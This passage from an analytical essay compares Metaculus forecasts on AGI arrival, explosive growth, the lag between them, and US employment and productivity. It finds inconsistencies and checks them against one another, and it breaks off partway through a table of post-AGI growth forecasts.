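The calculation is simpler with the fifteen-year question because its forecast is a probability, which was 58% in October 2025. The AGI forecast gives a 75% chance of AGI by October 2036. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.58 gives a 44% chance that AGI arrives by then and explosive growth follows by October 2051, fifteen years later.

This is very close to the 130% question. If its probability rises evenly between December 2035 and January 2055, it reaches 46% in October 2051, or 41% with the later distribution from February 2026.

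The 44% also underestimates the total probability of explosive growth by 2051, because it leaves out two cases. AGI might arrive in, say, 2040, and growth might explode eight years later. Or explosive growth might happen before AGI and not happen again afterward. The first case probably adds only a few percentage points, since just 25% of the AGI distribution is after October 2036, and some of that is after 2051. How much the second adds depends on how likely one thinks explosive growth is without AGI.

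The multiplication assumes that the chance of a boom after AGI is 58% whether AGI comes early or late. Suppose it is instead 70% if AGI arrives by October 2036 and 22% if it arrives later. The overall figure is still 58%, but the chance of early AGI followed by a boom rises to 53%. With 50% for early AGI and 82% for late AGI, that chance falls to 38%. Whatever the dependence between timing and growth, the chance must be between 33% (0.75 + 0.58 − 1) and 58%. The forecast on the 130% question is well inside this range.

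It also assumes that "human-level artificial intelligence" and the AGI question's four tests describe the same event. If human-level AI is harder to reach and arrives five years later, the 44% applies to late 2056. Even then, the two forecasts would differ by only about seven percentage points.

Forecasters' wide disagreement about the 58% is a bigger reason for caution. In December 2024, when the forecast was 59%, the quartiles of the individual forecasts were 25% and 75%, according to Metaculus. Someone who accepted the crowd's AGI dates would get 19% instead of 44% with the lower quartile, and 56% with the upper one, which puts the median growth date before 2052. A copy of the question from autumn 2024 shows a mean of 51.7% and a median of 57%. Using that mean gives 39%.

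The fifteen-year question can also show what kind of delay could produce a median growth date in the 2050s. Suppose explosive growth has a 58% chance of following each of the four earlier AGI dates (2027, 2029, 2033 and 2050), is equally likely to take 2, 7 or 12 years, and otherwise never comes. Its probability then reaches 25% in 2039 and 50% in 2057. For comparison, the quartiles on the 130% question in February 2026 were August 2038 and October 2059.

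This nearly reproduces the growth forecast, even though the typical delay is only seven years. The median is late mostly because there is a 42% chance of no boom. The exact year is only rough because it depends on the guess for late AGI. Using 2045 instead of 2050 gives a median of 2052. Some booms would presumably take longer than 15 years, which would make the median slightly earlier and could account for the probability that forecasters on the 130% question assign to the late 21st century and beyond.

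The same reconstruction gives about a 39% chance of explosive growth by the end of 2042. That is similar to the 34% from the 130% question, so the forecasts on the fifteen-year and 130% questions support each other. The forecast on Caplan's bet still doesn't fit, because it implies only a 15% chance (Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, 2024).

### Why the two calculations disagree

The lag question gives about a 76% chance that the first year of 25% growth comes no later than 15 years after AGI. Multiplying this by the 75% chance of AGI by October 2036 gives a 57% chance of such growth by late 2051, compared with 44% from the fifteen-year question. Most of the difference comes from cases where growth reaches 25% before AGI.

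If the probability on the lag question rises evenly between −1.59 and 3.36 years, about 33% is below zero. That leaves 43% for a first boom in the 15 years after AGI, which is less than the 58% on the fifteen-year question. But the fifteen-year question can resolve as yes even if the first boom began before AGI. For example, growth could reach 30% two years before AGI and still be at 30% two years after it. So the two forecasts are compatible if a little under half of the booms that begin before AGI produce another year of 30% growth after AGI.

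One could object that this fraction should be much higher, because a world economy already growing by 25% or more a year would be unlikely to slow down just as AGI arrives. If nearly all early booms continued, the lag question would imply a figure close to 76%, and forecasters on the fifteen-year question would look too pessimistic. Alternatively, the 33% could be too high.

The AGI dates suggest that a 33% chance of explosive growth coming before AGI is too high. Almost nobody seems to expect explosive growth by 2030, so for it to come first, AGI would have to arrive later than that. AGI has only about a 50% chance of arriving after November 2030. Explosive growth would therefore have to come first in about two thirds of those later-AGI futures to reach 33% overall.

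This is conceivable, since software might transform office work well before any robot passes the model-car test. But much of the world's output is food, buildings, transport and manufactured goods, so it is hard to see how total output could rise by a quarter in a year without robots at least that capable. Some lag forecasts may also be left over from when most people expected AGI much later and could more easily imagine a boom before it.

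The fifteen-year question is probably the better guide. It has more than twice as many forecasters, asks for a single probability and allows for the possibility that explosive growth never happens. Its result also agrees with that of the 130% question, although the same optimistic forecasters could have answered both. Together, the two results suggest that the gap of about 25 years between the medians is a poor estimate of how long forecasters think the change will take. It is fairer to say that they see a better-than-even chance of explosive growth within 15 years of AGI, and a large chance that it takes much longer or never happens.

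### Growth five years after AGI

A more direct check is to ask how fast the economy will be growing some years after AGI arrives. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) has 33 questions on this period. By default, forecasters assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. This assumption hardly affects the comparison, since Metaculus forecasters put the chance of extinction by then at 1%.

The October 2026 median forecast for world growth was 7.41%, with quartiles of 3.38% and 11.6%. The International Monetary Fund's projection for 2026 was 3.1%, according to Good Judgment Open's *In its April 2026 World Economic Outlook (WEO), will the IMF reduce* (2025). The median is therefore about 2.4 times today's rate and would double the world economy in under ten years. No modern economy of that size has grown nearly that fast. But even the upper quartile is less than half of the lag question's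 25%, and the lower quartile is so close to the current rate that AGI might have made almost no visible difference.

This seems to conflict with the median delay of 3.35 years between AGI and explosive growth. The lag question implies about a 54% chance that annual growth reaches 25% at least once within five years of AGI.

Whether this is a contradiction depends partly on what "average annual GDP growth" means in the title of the growth question. If it means the rate around the fifth year, there is only a 25% chance of it being above 11.6%. Growth would then have to reach 25% and fall back below 11.6% by year five in at least 29% of futures. This could happen if the boom came from a one-time burst of building robots and data centers, or if it ended before AGI arrived. Neither seems likely enough to account for more than half of all booms.

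If it means the average over all five years, the forecasts fit better. Four years of 3% growth and one of 25% average 7.1% a year, almost exactly the median. But the boom would have to be short, because two years at 25% would raise the average to 11.3%, near the upper quartile, and three would raise it to 15.7%. Forecasters who expected a lasting boom about three years after AGI should have a median closer to 11% than to 7%.

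The growth forecast fits the fifteen-year question much more easily. Suppose growth is 3.1% when AGI arrives and the rate then rises by the same proportion every year, about 19%, to reach 7.41% in the fifth. Growth would then reach 25% about 12 years after AGI and 30% about 13 years after it, within the 15-year limit. A forecaster who expected this path would answer yes to the fifteen-year question and about 12 years, rather than 3.35, to the lag question.

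Income forecasts suggest the same thing. The median for world output per person five years after AGI, counting only biological humans, was $25,700, with quartiles of $19,000 and $36,200. The upper quartile is 1.9 times the lower one, and three years of 25% annual growth would multiply output by about as much (1.95). If forecasters had given roughly even odds to such growth, they should have been less certain about income. But only 18 people answered, and some of them may not have thought about growth rates at all.

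The growth forecast is also unstable. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world’s real average annual* (2024) had a median of 9.45% and an upper quartile of 23.3%, with a 2.5% chance of growth above 100%. By October 2026 the upper quartile had halved, although the number of forecasters had risen only from 32 to 35. The older distribution put almost a quarter of its probability on growth near or above the explosive range, so it conflicted much less with the lag question.

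Metaculus scheduled the growth question to close and resolve on 1 January 2036. AGI would have to arrive by the start of 2031 for five years to have passed by then, and the October 2026 distribution gave that only slightly more than a 50% chance. Forecasters who took the schedule seriously would therefore have been thinking about futures with early AGI. If they believed that early AGI would arrive in an economy with too few chips and robots to make use of it, they could, without contradicting themselves, forecast modest growth five years after early AGI and much faster growth in futures where AGI comes later.

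## Employment and productivity forecasts set against the AGI date

Employment forecasts allow a more direct test than growth forecasts. The Labor Hub includes a forecast of US employment in 2035, and the Five Years After AGI series includes one for five years after AGI. If AGI arrives around 2030, in line with the median forecast, the two cover nearly the same date.

### How the Labor Hub works

The Hub, which went online on 20 April 2026, displays the results of a forecasting tournament. At launch, the tournament had 93 questions on US jobs, pay, hours, education and productivity. Most have separate forecasts for 2030 and 2035, and some also have one for 2027. Anyone can take part. Five paid Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for top scores on at least 75 resolved questions, also forecast and must explain their reasoning.

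The prize money totals $35,000: $5,000 for good comments, $10,000 for accuracy on questions that close by the end of 2030, and $20,000 for accuracy on later questions. Metaculus will not award the $20,000 until 2036. People who expect AGI to have upended the economy by then have little reason to compete for it, so the long-range questions may attract forecasters who expect a fairly normal 2035.

The Hub has two different figures for employment in 2035. Its introductory text gives a fall of 4% from 2025, while the Metaculus dashboard of 5 December 2026 gives a fall of 2.2%. The dashboard figure is the better one to work with, because it comes with a date, quartiles and a number of forecasters. These are some of the dashboard's forecasts for 2035:

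| Measure | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, change since 2025 | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% | 61 |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 3.9% | 2.2% to 7.0% | 50 |
| Unemployment rate of new graduates | 10.5% | 7.9% to 13.6% | 54 |
| Labor share of national income | 55.7% | 51.0% to 60.3% | 50 |
| Average weekly hours | 36.5 | 31.6 to 38.8 | 47 |
| Labor productivity, change since 2025 | +27.5% | +17.5% to +40.2% | 42 |

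Forecasters expect the share of the labor force that is long-term unemployed, meaning out of work for at least 27 weeks and still looking, to more than triple from about 1.2% today. They expect the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, to drop by about two percentage points between 2030 and 2035. They also expect 10% fewer software developers and 12% more registered nurses than in 2025. In these forecasts, AI does serious harm to some groups, but nearly everyone who works today would still have a job.

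### The employment test

In October 2026, the median forecast from 28 Metaculus forecasters was that the US employment-to-population ratio would be 39.7% five years after AGI, with quartiles of 17.7% and 55.6%. The actual ratio that month was 59.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows the same figure for November. The median forecast is therefore a fall of about a third, to below the pandemic low of 51.3%.

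The October forecast gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 8 November 2030, at least five years before late 2035. If the ratio is 39.7% or lower by late 2035 in half of the futures where AGI arrives by that date, the overall chance of such a low ratio is 25%. The true figure should be a little higher, because AGI could also arrive in 2032 and eliminate enough jobs within three years to push the ratio that low.

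The Hub's forecast is about the number of people with jobs, so comparing the two requires an estimate of the adult population. It was 275.7 million in October 2026 and had grown by about 134,000 a month since August. At that pace it would reach about 290 million by late 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) counted 163.7 million people with jobs in November 2025, which can stand in for the 2025 level. With these numbers, the two forecasts look like this:

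| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employment-to-population ratio** | | | |
| Labor Hub, 2035 | 50% | 55% | 59% |
| Five years after AGI | 17.7% | 39.7% | 55.6% |
| **Change in employment since 2025** | | | |
| Labor Hub, 2035 | −11% | −2% | +5% |
| Five years after AGI | −69% | −30% | −2% |

The Hub's median forecast, that employment will barely fall by 2035, is compatible with the forecast that AGI will probably be devastating for jobs. The post-AGI forecast gives a 75% chance of a ratio of 55.6% or lower. Combined with a 50% chance of AGI by late 2030, this implies a 37.5% chance of such a ratio in late 2035. Recessions, an aging population and weaker AI systems could easily add the 12 or so percentage points needed to put the Hub's median at 55%.

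The conflict is in the lower part of the distribution. If there is a 25% chance that employment falls by 30% or more, the lower quartile on the Hub should be −30% or worse, but it is −11%. The Hub's quartiles don't give the exact probability of a fall that large. If the lower half of the distribution follows a normal curve, the probability is about 2%, and with a fatter tail it might be 5%, still far below 25%.

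### Ways to reconcile the two

Population growth can't account for the gap. The adult population would have to grow by a third between 2025 and 2035, to about 366 million, for a ratio of 39.7% to mean that employment fell by only 11%. Growth is more likely to slow. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker describing net immigration as close to zero. If the population stopped growing, the same ratio would mean that employment fell by 33%.

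The no-extinction condition doesn't narrow the gap much either, at least with the crowd's own numbers. Hub forecasts can only be scored in futures where humanity survives, so if early AGI often kills everyone, the remaining futures are mostly ones without early AGI. A 1% risk of extinction barely changes the forecasts. But in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the Metaculus staff member who announced the series put the risk at around 60%. If that risk applied in full within five years of AGI, the chance of AGI by late 2030 would drop from 50% to 29% in the surviving futures, and the chance of massive job losses would drop from 25% to 14%. This would narrow the gap considerably, but it requires Hub forecasters to be far more pessimistic about extinction than the crowd is.

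Employment might fall and then recover. The AGI forecast gives a 25% chance of AGI before late March 2028, which would leave more than two and a half years for a recovery between five years after AGI and the end of 2035. But shrinking a 30% fall to 11% would require about 30 million more jobs, which would take more than 50 years at the average payroll growth of 48,000 a month in the year before October 2026. Employment recovered much faster after the pandemic, when people mostly went back to work that still needed doing. It is less clear why jobs would return if machines had taken over the work. Even if employment recovered fully in every future with AGI before late March 2028, the later half of the early-AGI futures would still leave a 12.5% chance of a 30% fall.

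Timing could also reconcile the forecasts, but only if its effect were very large. The 39.7% applies to AGI whenever it comes, and early AGI might eliminate fewer jobs within five years because there would be fewer robots and chips. Suppose Hub forecasters put 5% on a 30% fall by 2035. The chance of such a fall within five years of an early AGI could then be at most 10%, so the chance after a later AGI would have to be at least 90% for the overall chance to be 50%. The question's closing date also weakens this explanation. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.’s employment to population* (2024) closes on 1 January 2036, like the growth question, so it too favors forecasts about early AGI.

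The definition of AGI is a more promising explanation. Metaculus introduces the series without defining the term, and forecasters who imagine a third of employment vanishing in five years may be thinking of a system that can do almost any job cheaply, rather than one that passes an exam and assembles a model car. If they gave that kind of AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by late 2030, half of that would be 5%, and the forecasts would no longer conflict. The 10% figure is plausible, since the median date on LEAP's definition, which includes cost, is 2050. But if this explanation is right, anyone who combines the 2030 date with the 39.7% is joining forecasts about two different technologies.

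### How much depends on who answered

At most 28 of the 61 people who forecast employment for 2035 also answered the post-AGI question, and the overlap may be far smaller. People who choose to forecast the world after AGI probably take AGI more seriously than people who join a tournament about the labor market. The labor market forecasters may expect AGI later. Their forecasts are consistent if they give AGI about a 10% chance of arriving by late 2030, even if they agree with the other group about what it would do to jobs.

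The post-AGI forecast also comes from so few people that it can move a lot. When only 16 people had answered, the Metaculus median was 47.6%. That ratio in late 2035 would mean about 16% fewer jobs than in 2025, which is close to the Hub's lower quartile, so there would hardly be a conflict. The median was 37.5% by July 2025, with 23 forecasters, and 41.2% that November, with 27. It has been fairly steady since then, but the lower quartile fell from 25% to 17.7% by October 2026, while the number of forecasters rose by just one. The claim that the crowd expects AGI to put a third of workers out of a job is therefore based on the forecasts of a few dozen people at most.

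The Hub's question format may also keep its forecasts close together. Its dashboard gives the distance between the quartiles as a share of the scale on which forecasters draw their curves, which implies that the employment scale for 2035 is about 60 percentage points wide. Since the scale includes the upper quartile of +4.5%, it can't reach much below −55%, so it leaves out the lower quartile of the post-AGI forecast, a fall of 69%. Even if forecasters can put probability beyond the ends of the scale, its range suggests that a 20% fall is already extreme.

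Forecasters on the Hub disagree with one another. By the dashboard's measure, the average forecaster's curve for employment in 2035 is 11% of the scale, or about 6.6 percentage points, away from the combined curve. This is three times the shift needed to turn the median fall into a gain, but much less than the 19 points between the Hub's lower quartile and the 30% fall that the post-AGI forecast implies.

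### Why displacement could be slow

In their comments, the Pro Forecasters give reasons to believe the Hub's milder numbers. Patrick Molgaard thinks jobs may disappear more slowly than AI's abilities would suggest. Metaculus credits him with the comparison to photo processing. For the share of the population with jobs to fall by a third in five years, occupations with two thirds of all American jobs would have to shrink by half, as photo processing did, while the rest held steady. Molgaard is also quite skeptical that AI caused most of the layoffs companies have blamed on it.

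Another Pro Forecaster cites the "O-ring" idea, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a job is a chain of tasks and the result is only as good as the weakest one, automating nine tasks out of ten makes the person who does the tenth more valuable. The same forecaster expects new kinds of jobs to appear and cheaper services to attract more customers. For example, a law firm whose contracts cost half as much might write three times as many.

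However, these reasons apply mainly to 2030. By 2035, the same forecaster expects AI to have improved enough to outweigh all of them and cause mass unemployment by the standard of today's 4%, unless a backlash pauses AI or something else stalls progress. Ľuboš Saloky, also a Pro Forecaster, expects employment to be about 11% lower by 2035, counting people who have given up looking for work. He thinks AI saves labor faster than people can find new uses for that labor, and that most of the gains will go to owners of capital. His central forecast is about the same as the crowd's lower quartile.

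Politics could slow the change further. One forecaster on the Metaculus Hub names the policy response as a main source of uncertainty, since regulation might keep AI from doing everything it can. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode with the chief executive of Metaculus, also discuss the growing role of regulation and licensing. A state that requires a licensed person to sign off on a diagnosis or a building plan can preserve that person's job long after software does most of the work. But competition speeds adoption. The Metaculus forecaster also suggests watching the heaviest users of AI, who may force slower competitors to catch up.

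Licensing, weakest links and slow-moving companies don't reconcile the two forecasts, because they would also protect jobs in the five years after AGI. Anyone persuaded by these arguments should therefore raise the 39.7%. The best reason not to raise it is that AGI might remove some of these obstacles, for example by doing the last human task in the chain or by helping new companies grow much faster than they do now.

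### Older forecasts of a collapse in employment

Before the Hub existed, Metaculus had questions about a sharp fall in the employment ratio. Its question *Will the US employment-population ratio fall below the COVID-19 low (51.3%)* covers a fall in any month of a given year, "due to AI or otherwise". In December 2024, forecasters gave this a 15% chance for 2030. By November 2025, 45 forecasters gave it an 8% chance.

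That fits the Hub's forecast very well, even though the two crowds were asked in different ways and about a year apart. Assuming the same population growth as before, a ratio of 51.3% in 2030 would mean about 11.5% fewer jobs than in 2025. The Hub's 2030 forecast has a median of −0.9% and a lower quartile of −6.2%, so if its lower half is bell-shaped, the chance of a fall that large is about 9%. Only the forecast tied to AGI differs from the forecasts tied to calendar years, which agree with one another.

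Forecasters give more extreme outcomes almost no chance. In November 2025, 106 forecasters gave a 0.3% chance on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 50% before 2027?* (will_aldred, 2024). On Metaculus' *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 30% before 2030?* (2024), 32 forecasters gave 1%. In the post-AGI forecast, however, the chance of a ratio below 30% within five years of AGI is nearly 40%.

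These numbers are compatible, because five years after AGI will almost certainly be later than 2030. But the forecasts imply that a fast collapse in employment is unlikely. The October 2026 AGI forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by late March 2028. If employment fell in equal steps from 59.3% to 39.7% over the following five years, it would pass the pandemic low after about two years, in the spring of 2030. By this reasoning, the chance of passing it by the end of 2030 should be around 16%, twice the November 2025 forecast. That forecast was made when the AGI median was still in 2033, so it may be out of date, but this doesn't explain the Hub's figure of about 9%.

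### How much of the decline forecasters attribute to AI

Few of the Hub's questions mention AI, so a forecast of falling employment could reflect aging or an expected recession. Metaculus argues that AI is the main cause, partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment growth of about 3% over a decade despite an aging population. A better test is the Hub's second set of employment forecasts, which assume that AI benchmarks stagnate and AI stays at roughly its 2026 level.

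| Change in employment, 2025 to 2035 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | −11.3% | −2.2% | +4.5% | 61 |
| AI benchmarks stagnate | −5.2% | +0.7% | +6.0% | 48 |
| Real GDP growth is positive | −10.0% | −1.2% | +5.2% | 41 |

The first two medians differ by 2.9 percentage points, or about 4.8 million jobs, which is a rough estimate of the jobs forecasters think will be lost to further AI progress by 2035. Ruling out a shrinking economy raises the median by only one point, so the possibility of recession explains less of the expected decline than AI does.

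The estimate also shows a weakness in Metaculus' comparison with the official projection. The Hub's median is 5.3 points below the projection, but under stagnation the gap shrinks by only a little over half. The remaining 2.4 points must come from something other than better AI. Forecasters on the stagnation version of Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* mention demographics and low immigration. They also expect today's AI to keep eliminating some jobs as it gets cheaper and people learn to use it better. One Pro Forecaster expects effects of this kind to be "wide and shallow", with the labor market absorbing most of them.

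The 2.9 points probably understate the effect of AI progress, because the unconditional forecast already includes some chance of stagnation. If that chance were 20%, and medians behaved like averages, the difference between progress and stagnation would be 3.7 points. Stagnation might also bring a crash in technology shares, which forecasters list as a risk and which would eliminate jobs for a different reason. However, the two questions have different forecasters, so Metaculus plans to repeat the comparison with only its Pro Forecasters.

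Forecasters treat AI progress mainly as a risk of large losses. AI stagnation raises the lower quartile of their forecast by 6.2 points but the upper quartile by only 1.5. Even 6.2 points is small for a group that is supposed to believe in a 50% chance of AGI by late 2030, given that AGI would mean about 49 million fewer jobs in the median case.

### The productivity test

If AGI arrives around 2030 and companies put it to use, labor productivity (output per hour) should grow faster after 2030 than before. The Hub's median forecasts instead imply that US productivity growth will slow from 2.9% a year between 2025 and 2030 to 2.0% a year between 2030 and 2035. They put productivity 15.4% above its 2025 level in 2030 and 27.5% above it in 2035.

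The slowdown isn't conclusive on its own, because each median is about a level in one year, and the future that is in the middle in 2030 may not be in the middle in 2035. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

| | Productivity in 2030 | Productivity in 2035 | Growth from 2030 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives and spreads fast | +5% | +60% | 52% |
| AI disappoints | +15% | +20% | 4% |
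| Early gains run out | +25% | +28% | 2% |
| Median | +15% | +28% | 4% |

The median levels, +15% and +28%, suggest growth of about 11% over the second five years, which happens in none of the three futures. They also don't show that productivity booms in one future, since the 2035 median would be the same whether productivity there rose by 60% or 600%.

Anyone who accepts both median forecasts, +15.4% by 2030 and +27.5% by 2035, must expect productivity growth to slow after 2030 in some futures. If growth after 2030 were at least as fast as before in every future, any future that reached +15.4% by 2030 would reach at least about +33.2% by 2035, since 1.154 × 1.154 is about 1.332. At least half of futures reach +15.4% by 2030, so the 2035 median would also be at least about +33.2%, above the forecast of +27.5%.

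The quartiles show which ones:

| | Growth a year, 2025 to 2030 | Growth a year, 2030 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Median | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Upper quartile | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The growth rate stays the same at the pessimistic end of the forecast but slows at the optimistic end, where AGI should make the most difference. The forecast gives a 25% chance that productivity will be above +26.1% in 2030. In those cases, productivity would pass +59% by 2035 if growth continued at the same pace. But if the upper half of the 2035 distribution is bell-shaped, the chance of productivity being that high is only about 5%. Growth would therefore have to slow after 2030 in at least four fifths of the cases above +26.1%.

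This could be reasonable if office software delivers its gains before 2030 and gains from construction, care and other physical work come more slowly afterward. More likely, the forecasters didn't compare the two years very carefully. Only 31 people answered for 2030 and 42 for 2035. Both questions also use a scale about 60 percentage points wide, which leaves less room for a boom over ten years than over five.

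The productivity forecasts look even stranger when combined with those for employment and hours. Between 2030 and 2035, the median forecasts are for employment to fall by 1.3%, the working week to shrink by 4% and productivity to rise by 10.5%. Together these imply that US output would grow by only 4.6% in five years, or 0.9% a year, compared with about 2.7% a year up to 2030 by the same calculation. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 1.7% a year in the long run, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), so the Hub's medians imply about half the ordinary growth rate in the years right after AGI. Multiplying medians is only approximate, especially if hours fall most where productivity rises most. But probably few forecasters would have given these three answers if they had first been asked how fast the economy would grow.

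The Hub's upper quartile for productivity is easier to reconcile with AGI than its lower quartile for employment. Combining the AGI date with the 7.41% median for world growth after AGI gives a 25% chance of growth at least that fast. If US output grew at that average rate from 2030 to 2035 and total hours didn't rise, productivity would rise 43% in those five years, more than the Hub's upper quartile of +40% for the whole decade. If growth instead climbed gradually to 7.41% in the fifth year, productivity would rise about 30%. A modest 8% gain before 2030 would bring the decade's total to +41%, just above the upper quartile.

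This assumes that most people keep their jobs. If AGI arrived in late 2030 and both post-AGI median forecasts came true, the United States would produce 30% to 43% more by late 2035 with about 29% fewer workers. Output per worker would rise 83% to 101% in five years, compared with the Hub's median forecast of a 10.5% rise in output per hour.

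## Whether the implied lag has stayed the same

Between February 2025 and December 2026, forecasters added about three years to their forecast date for AGI and then reversed the change. If they believe that AI's abilities drive its economic effects, they should have changed their growth and employment forecasts too.

### How consistent forecasters react to news

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and explosive growth in 2035. Then a robot assembles a complicated engine on its own, and she moves her AGI forecast to 2028. Her reasons for expecting a five-year delay haven't changed, so she should move her forecast for explosive growth to 2033. If she instead reads that most large companies have given up on their AI projects, she might keep her AGI forecast at 2030 but lengthen the delay to ten years, and so expect explosive growth in 2040.

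| | AGI date | Lag | Growth date |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about AI's abilities | Moves | Stays | Moves with the AGI date |
| News about adoption | Stays | Moves | Moves with the lag |
| Forecasters update only the AGI date | Moves | Stays | Stays |

The lag is the same in the first and third rows, so a steady lag could come from careful forecasters reacting to news about abilities, or from people who answered the question and then forgot about it. The growth date distinguishes the two cases.

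### The AGI date and the growth date

In 2020 the median forecast put AGI 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That median then fell quickly, as did the one for the easier question on weakly general AI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year.

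By February 2025, the AGI median was 4 April 2030, from 1,499 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). By October it had moved later, to June 2033. News about AI's abilities probably explains part of this shift. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, because of what he had seen that year. The AGI median was still April 2033 on 26 February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, but by July it had moved earlier, to November 2030.

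The lag median was 3.45 years in February 2025, from 62 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*. Later readings of the lag and of the 130% question come from Metaculus and from Longterm Wiki's *Transformative AI Date*:

| Reading | AGI median | Lag median | AGI date plus lag | 130% question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 3.45 years | September 2033 | March 2051 (autumn 2024) |
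| October 2025 | June 2033 | 3.36 years | October 2036 | January 2055 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 4.07 years | May 2037 | October 2059 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | 3.35 years | March 2034 | n/a |

Adding the median lag to the median AGI date gives only a rough date for economic transformation. That implied date moved three years and eight months later in one year, then more than three years earlier in five months. The early December AGI median of April 2030 plus July's lag gives August 2033, one month from where the implied date started. Nearly all of the movement comes from changes in the AGI date.

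At first, the median for the 130% question moved about as much as the AGI median. It rose by 3.8 years from autumn 2024 to October 2025, while the AGI median rose by 3.2 years between February and October 2025. This matches the prediction in the first row of the earlier table and is some evidence that forecasters link the two questions.

The lag between the median AGI date and the median growth date was about 21 years in the first reading and 21.6 years in October 2025. By February 2026 it had grown to 26.5 years, because the AGI date had moved two months earlier and the growth date almost five years later. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about adoption that winter, but the lag had returned to its old value by July.

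The five-year change is also smaller than it sounds, because the growth forecast is spread so widely over the coming century that a small change in probability moves its median a long way. In October 2025, the chance of a year of 30% growth by January 2055 was 50%. In the February distribution, it was about 44%, assuming the probability rises evenly between the quartiles.

Forecasts on other questions moved by different amounts, or in the wrong direction. Between July 2025 and February 2026, the median date for transformative AI rose by about three years, from June 2037 to May 2040, according to Metaculus and Longterm Wiki, while the median on the 130% question rose by nine years. Both questions had over 100 forecasters.

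The forecast chance of a four-year doubling of world output before 2050 rose from 34% in autumn 2024 to 43% in October 2025, although it should have fallen as the AGI forecast moved later. By that October, it closely matched the forecast from the 130% question, which is about a year of 30% growth. The two had not matched in autumn 2024, when the Metaculus median for the 130% question was March 2051. That implied a chance of almost 50% by the end of 2049, about 15 points above the doubling forecast. The two forecasts came to agree by moving in opposite directions, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared view than it looked.

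A better test would be whether the growth date came back when the AGI date did in 2026. The October 2059 median was recorded too early to settle this, because most of the AGI date's return came after February.

### What a steady lag could mean

Forecasters might believe that the lag depends on how long it takes to build power plants, robots and factories and to change the law, and that this would take the same number of years whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2033. In that case, they have no reason to change their lag forecast when their AGI date changes.

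A later AGI date should somewhat shorten the lag between AGI and economic transformation, because companies can prepare while they wait. If half of a three-year wait counts toward the preparation they would otherwise do after AGI, the lag should have been about a year and a half shorter when forecasters expected AGI in 2033 than when they expected it in 2030. The lag was 3.45 years when they expected AGI in 2030. When they expected it in 2033, the lag was 3.36 years in October 2025 and 4.07 years in February 2026.

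The other explanation is that hardly anyone has revisited the question. The number of forecasters rose from 62 in February 2025 to 69 in July 2026, when Metaculus showed the 3.35-year median. The AGI question gained about 400 over roughly the same period. These totals don't show how many of the original forecasters updated, but the site gives them little reason to. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, which introduced a button for confirming an old forecast, acknowledges that some forecasts "grow stale". Pressing the button makes the forecast count as recent, which gives it more weight in the community prediction, but doesn't improve the forecaster's score. An old forecast of a three-year lag could therefore come from someone who still believes it or from someone who forgot about the question in 2023.

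Forecasters have neglected the human population question in the Five Years After AGI series. In early 2026, when the median date for AGI was August 2032, 41 forecasters had a median of 8.79 billion for the population five years after AGI, according to Longterm Wiki. By October, the AGI median had moved 21 months earlier, but Metaculus still showed 8.79 billion and 41 forecasters. The world adds roughly 70 million people a year, so anyone who had moved their AGI date that much should have lowered their population forecast by about 120 million. This is one of the easiest updates in the series because population depends far more on the date than on anything AGI might do in five years.

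The lag question isn't that neglected, as at least some forecasters are still updating it. Its median was 3.43 years in autumn 2024 and 4.16 in July 2025, and it has moved back and forth between about 3.4 and 4.1 at least twice. Its lower quartile rose from −2.24 years in February 2025 to −1.59 in October and −1.24 in February 2026. The rise makes sense, because every year without a boom leaves less time for one to start before AGI.

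The change may reflect only a few people's forecasts, though. Only about 2% to 4% of the total probability has to shift from below the median to above it to move the median from 3.36 to 4.07 years. That is the share of one or two people in a crowd of 66, and recent forecasts get more weight than old ones.

The median can also change when nobody changes their mind. In an example from the Metaculus FAQ, the community prediction drops from 60% to 50% when one of three forecasters withdraws, although the other two keep their forecasts. Metaculus can also withdraw forecasts automatically, and it announced updates to this system on 18 June 2025. Some of the movement since then in questions with few forecasts could come from old forecasts expiring.

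The readings look more like those of a crowd that neglects its forecast and occasionally updates it than those of a crowd with a settled belief in a structural delay. A crowd with that belief would have less reason to move its median by eight months and back again twice, with no clear connection to the AGI date. So the lag's steadiness between early 2025 and July 2026 is a poor reason to trust the figure of 3.35 years.

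### Growth and employment five years after AGI

Forecasts for five years after AGI should also stay fairly still when only the AGI date moves. Changes in them should mostly reflect new beliefs about what AGI would do to the economy. These are the readings from Metaculus for growth and from Metaculus for employment, together with later ones:

| Forecast | Reading | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters |
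|---|---|---|---|---|
| World growth | October 2024 | 9.27% | 3.44% to 20.4% | 25 |
| | June 2025 | 9.45% | 3.9% to 23.3% | 32 |
| | October 2026 | 7.41% | 3.38% to 11.6% | 35 |
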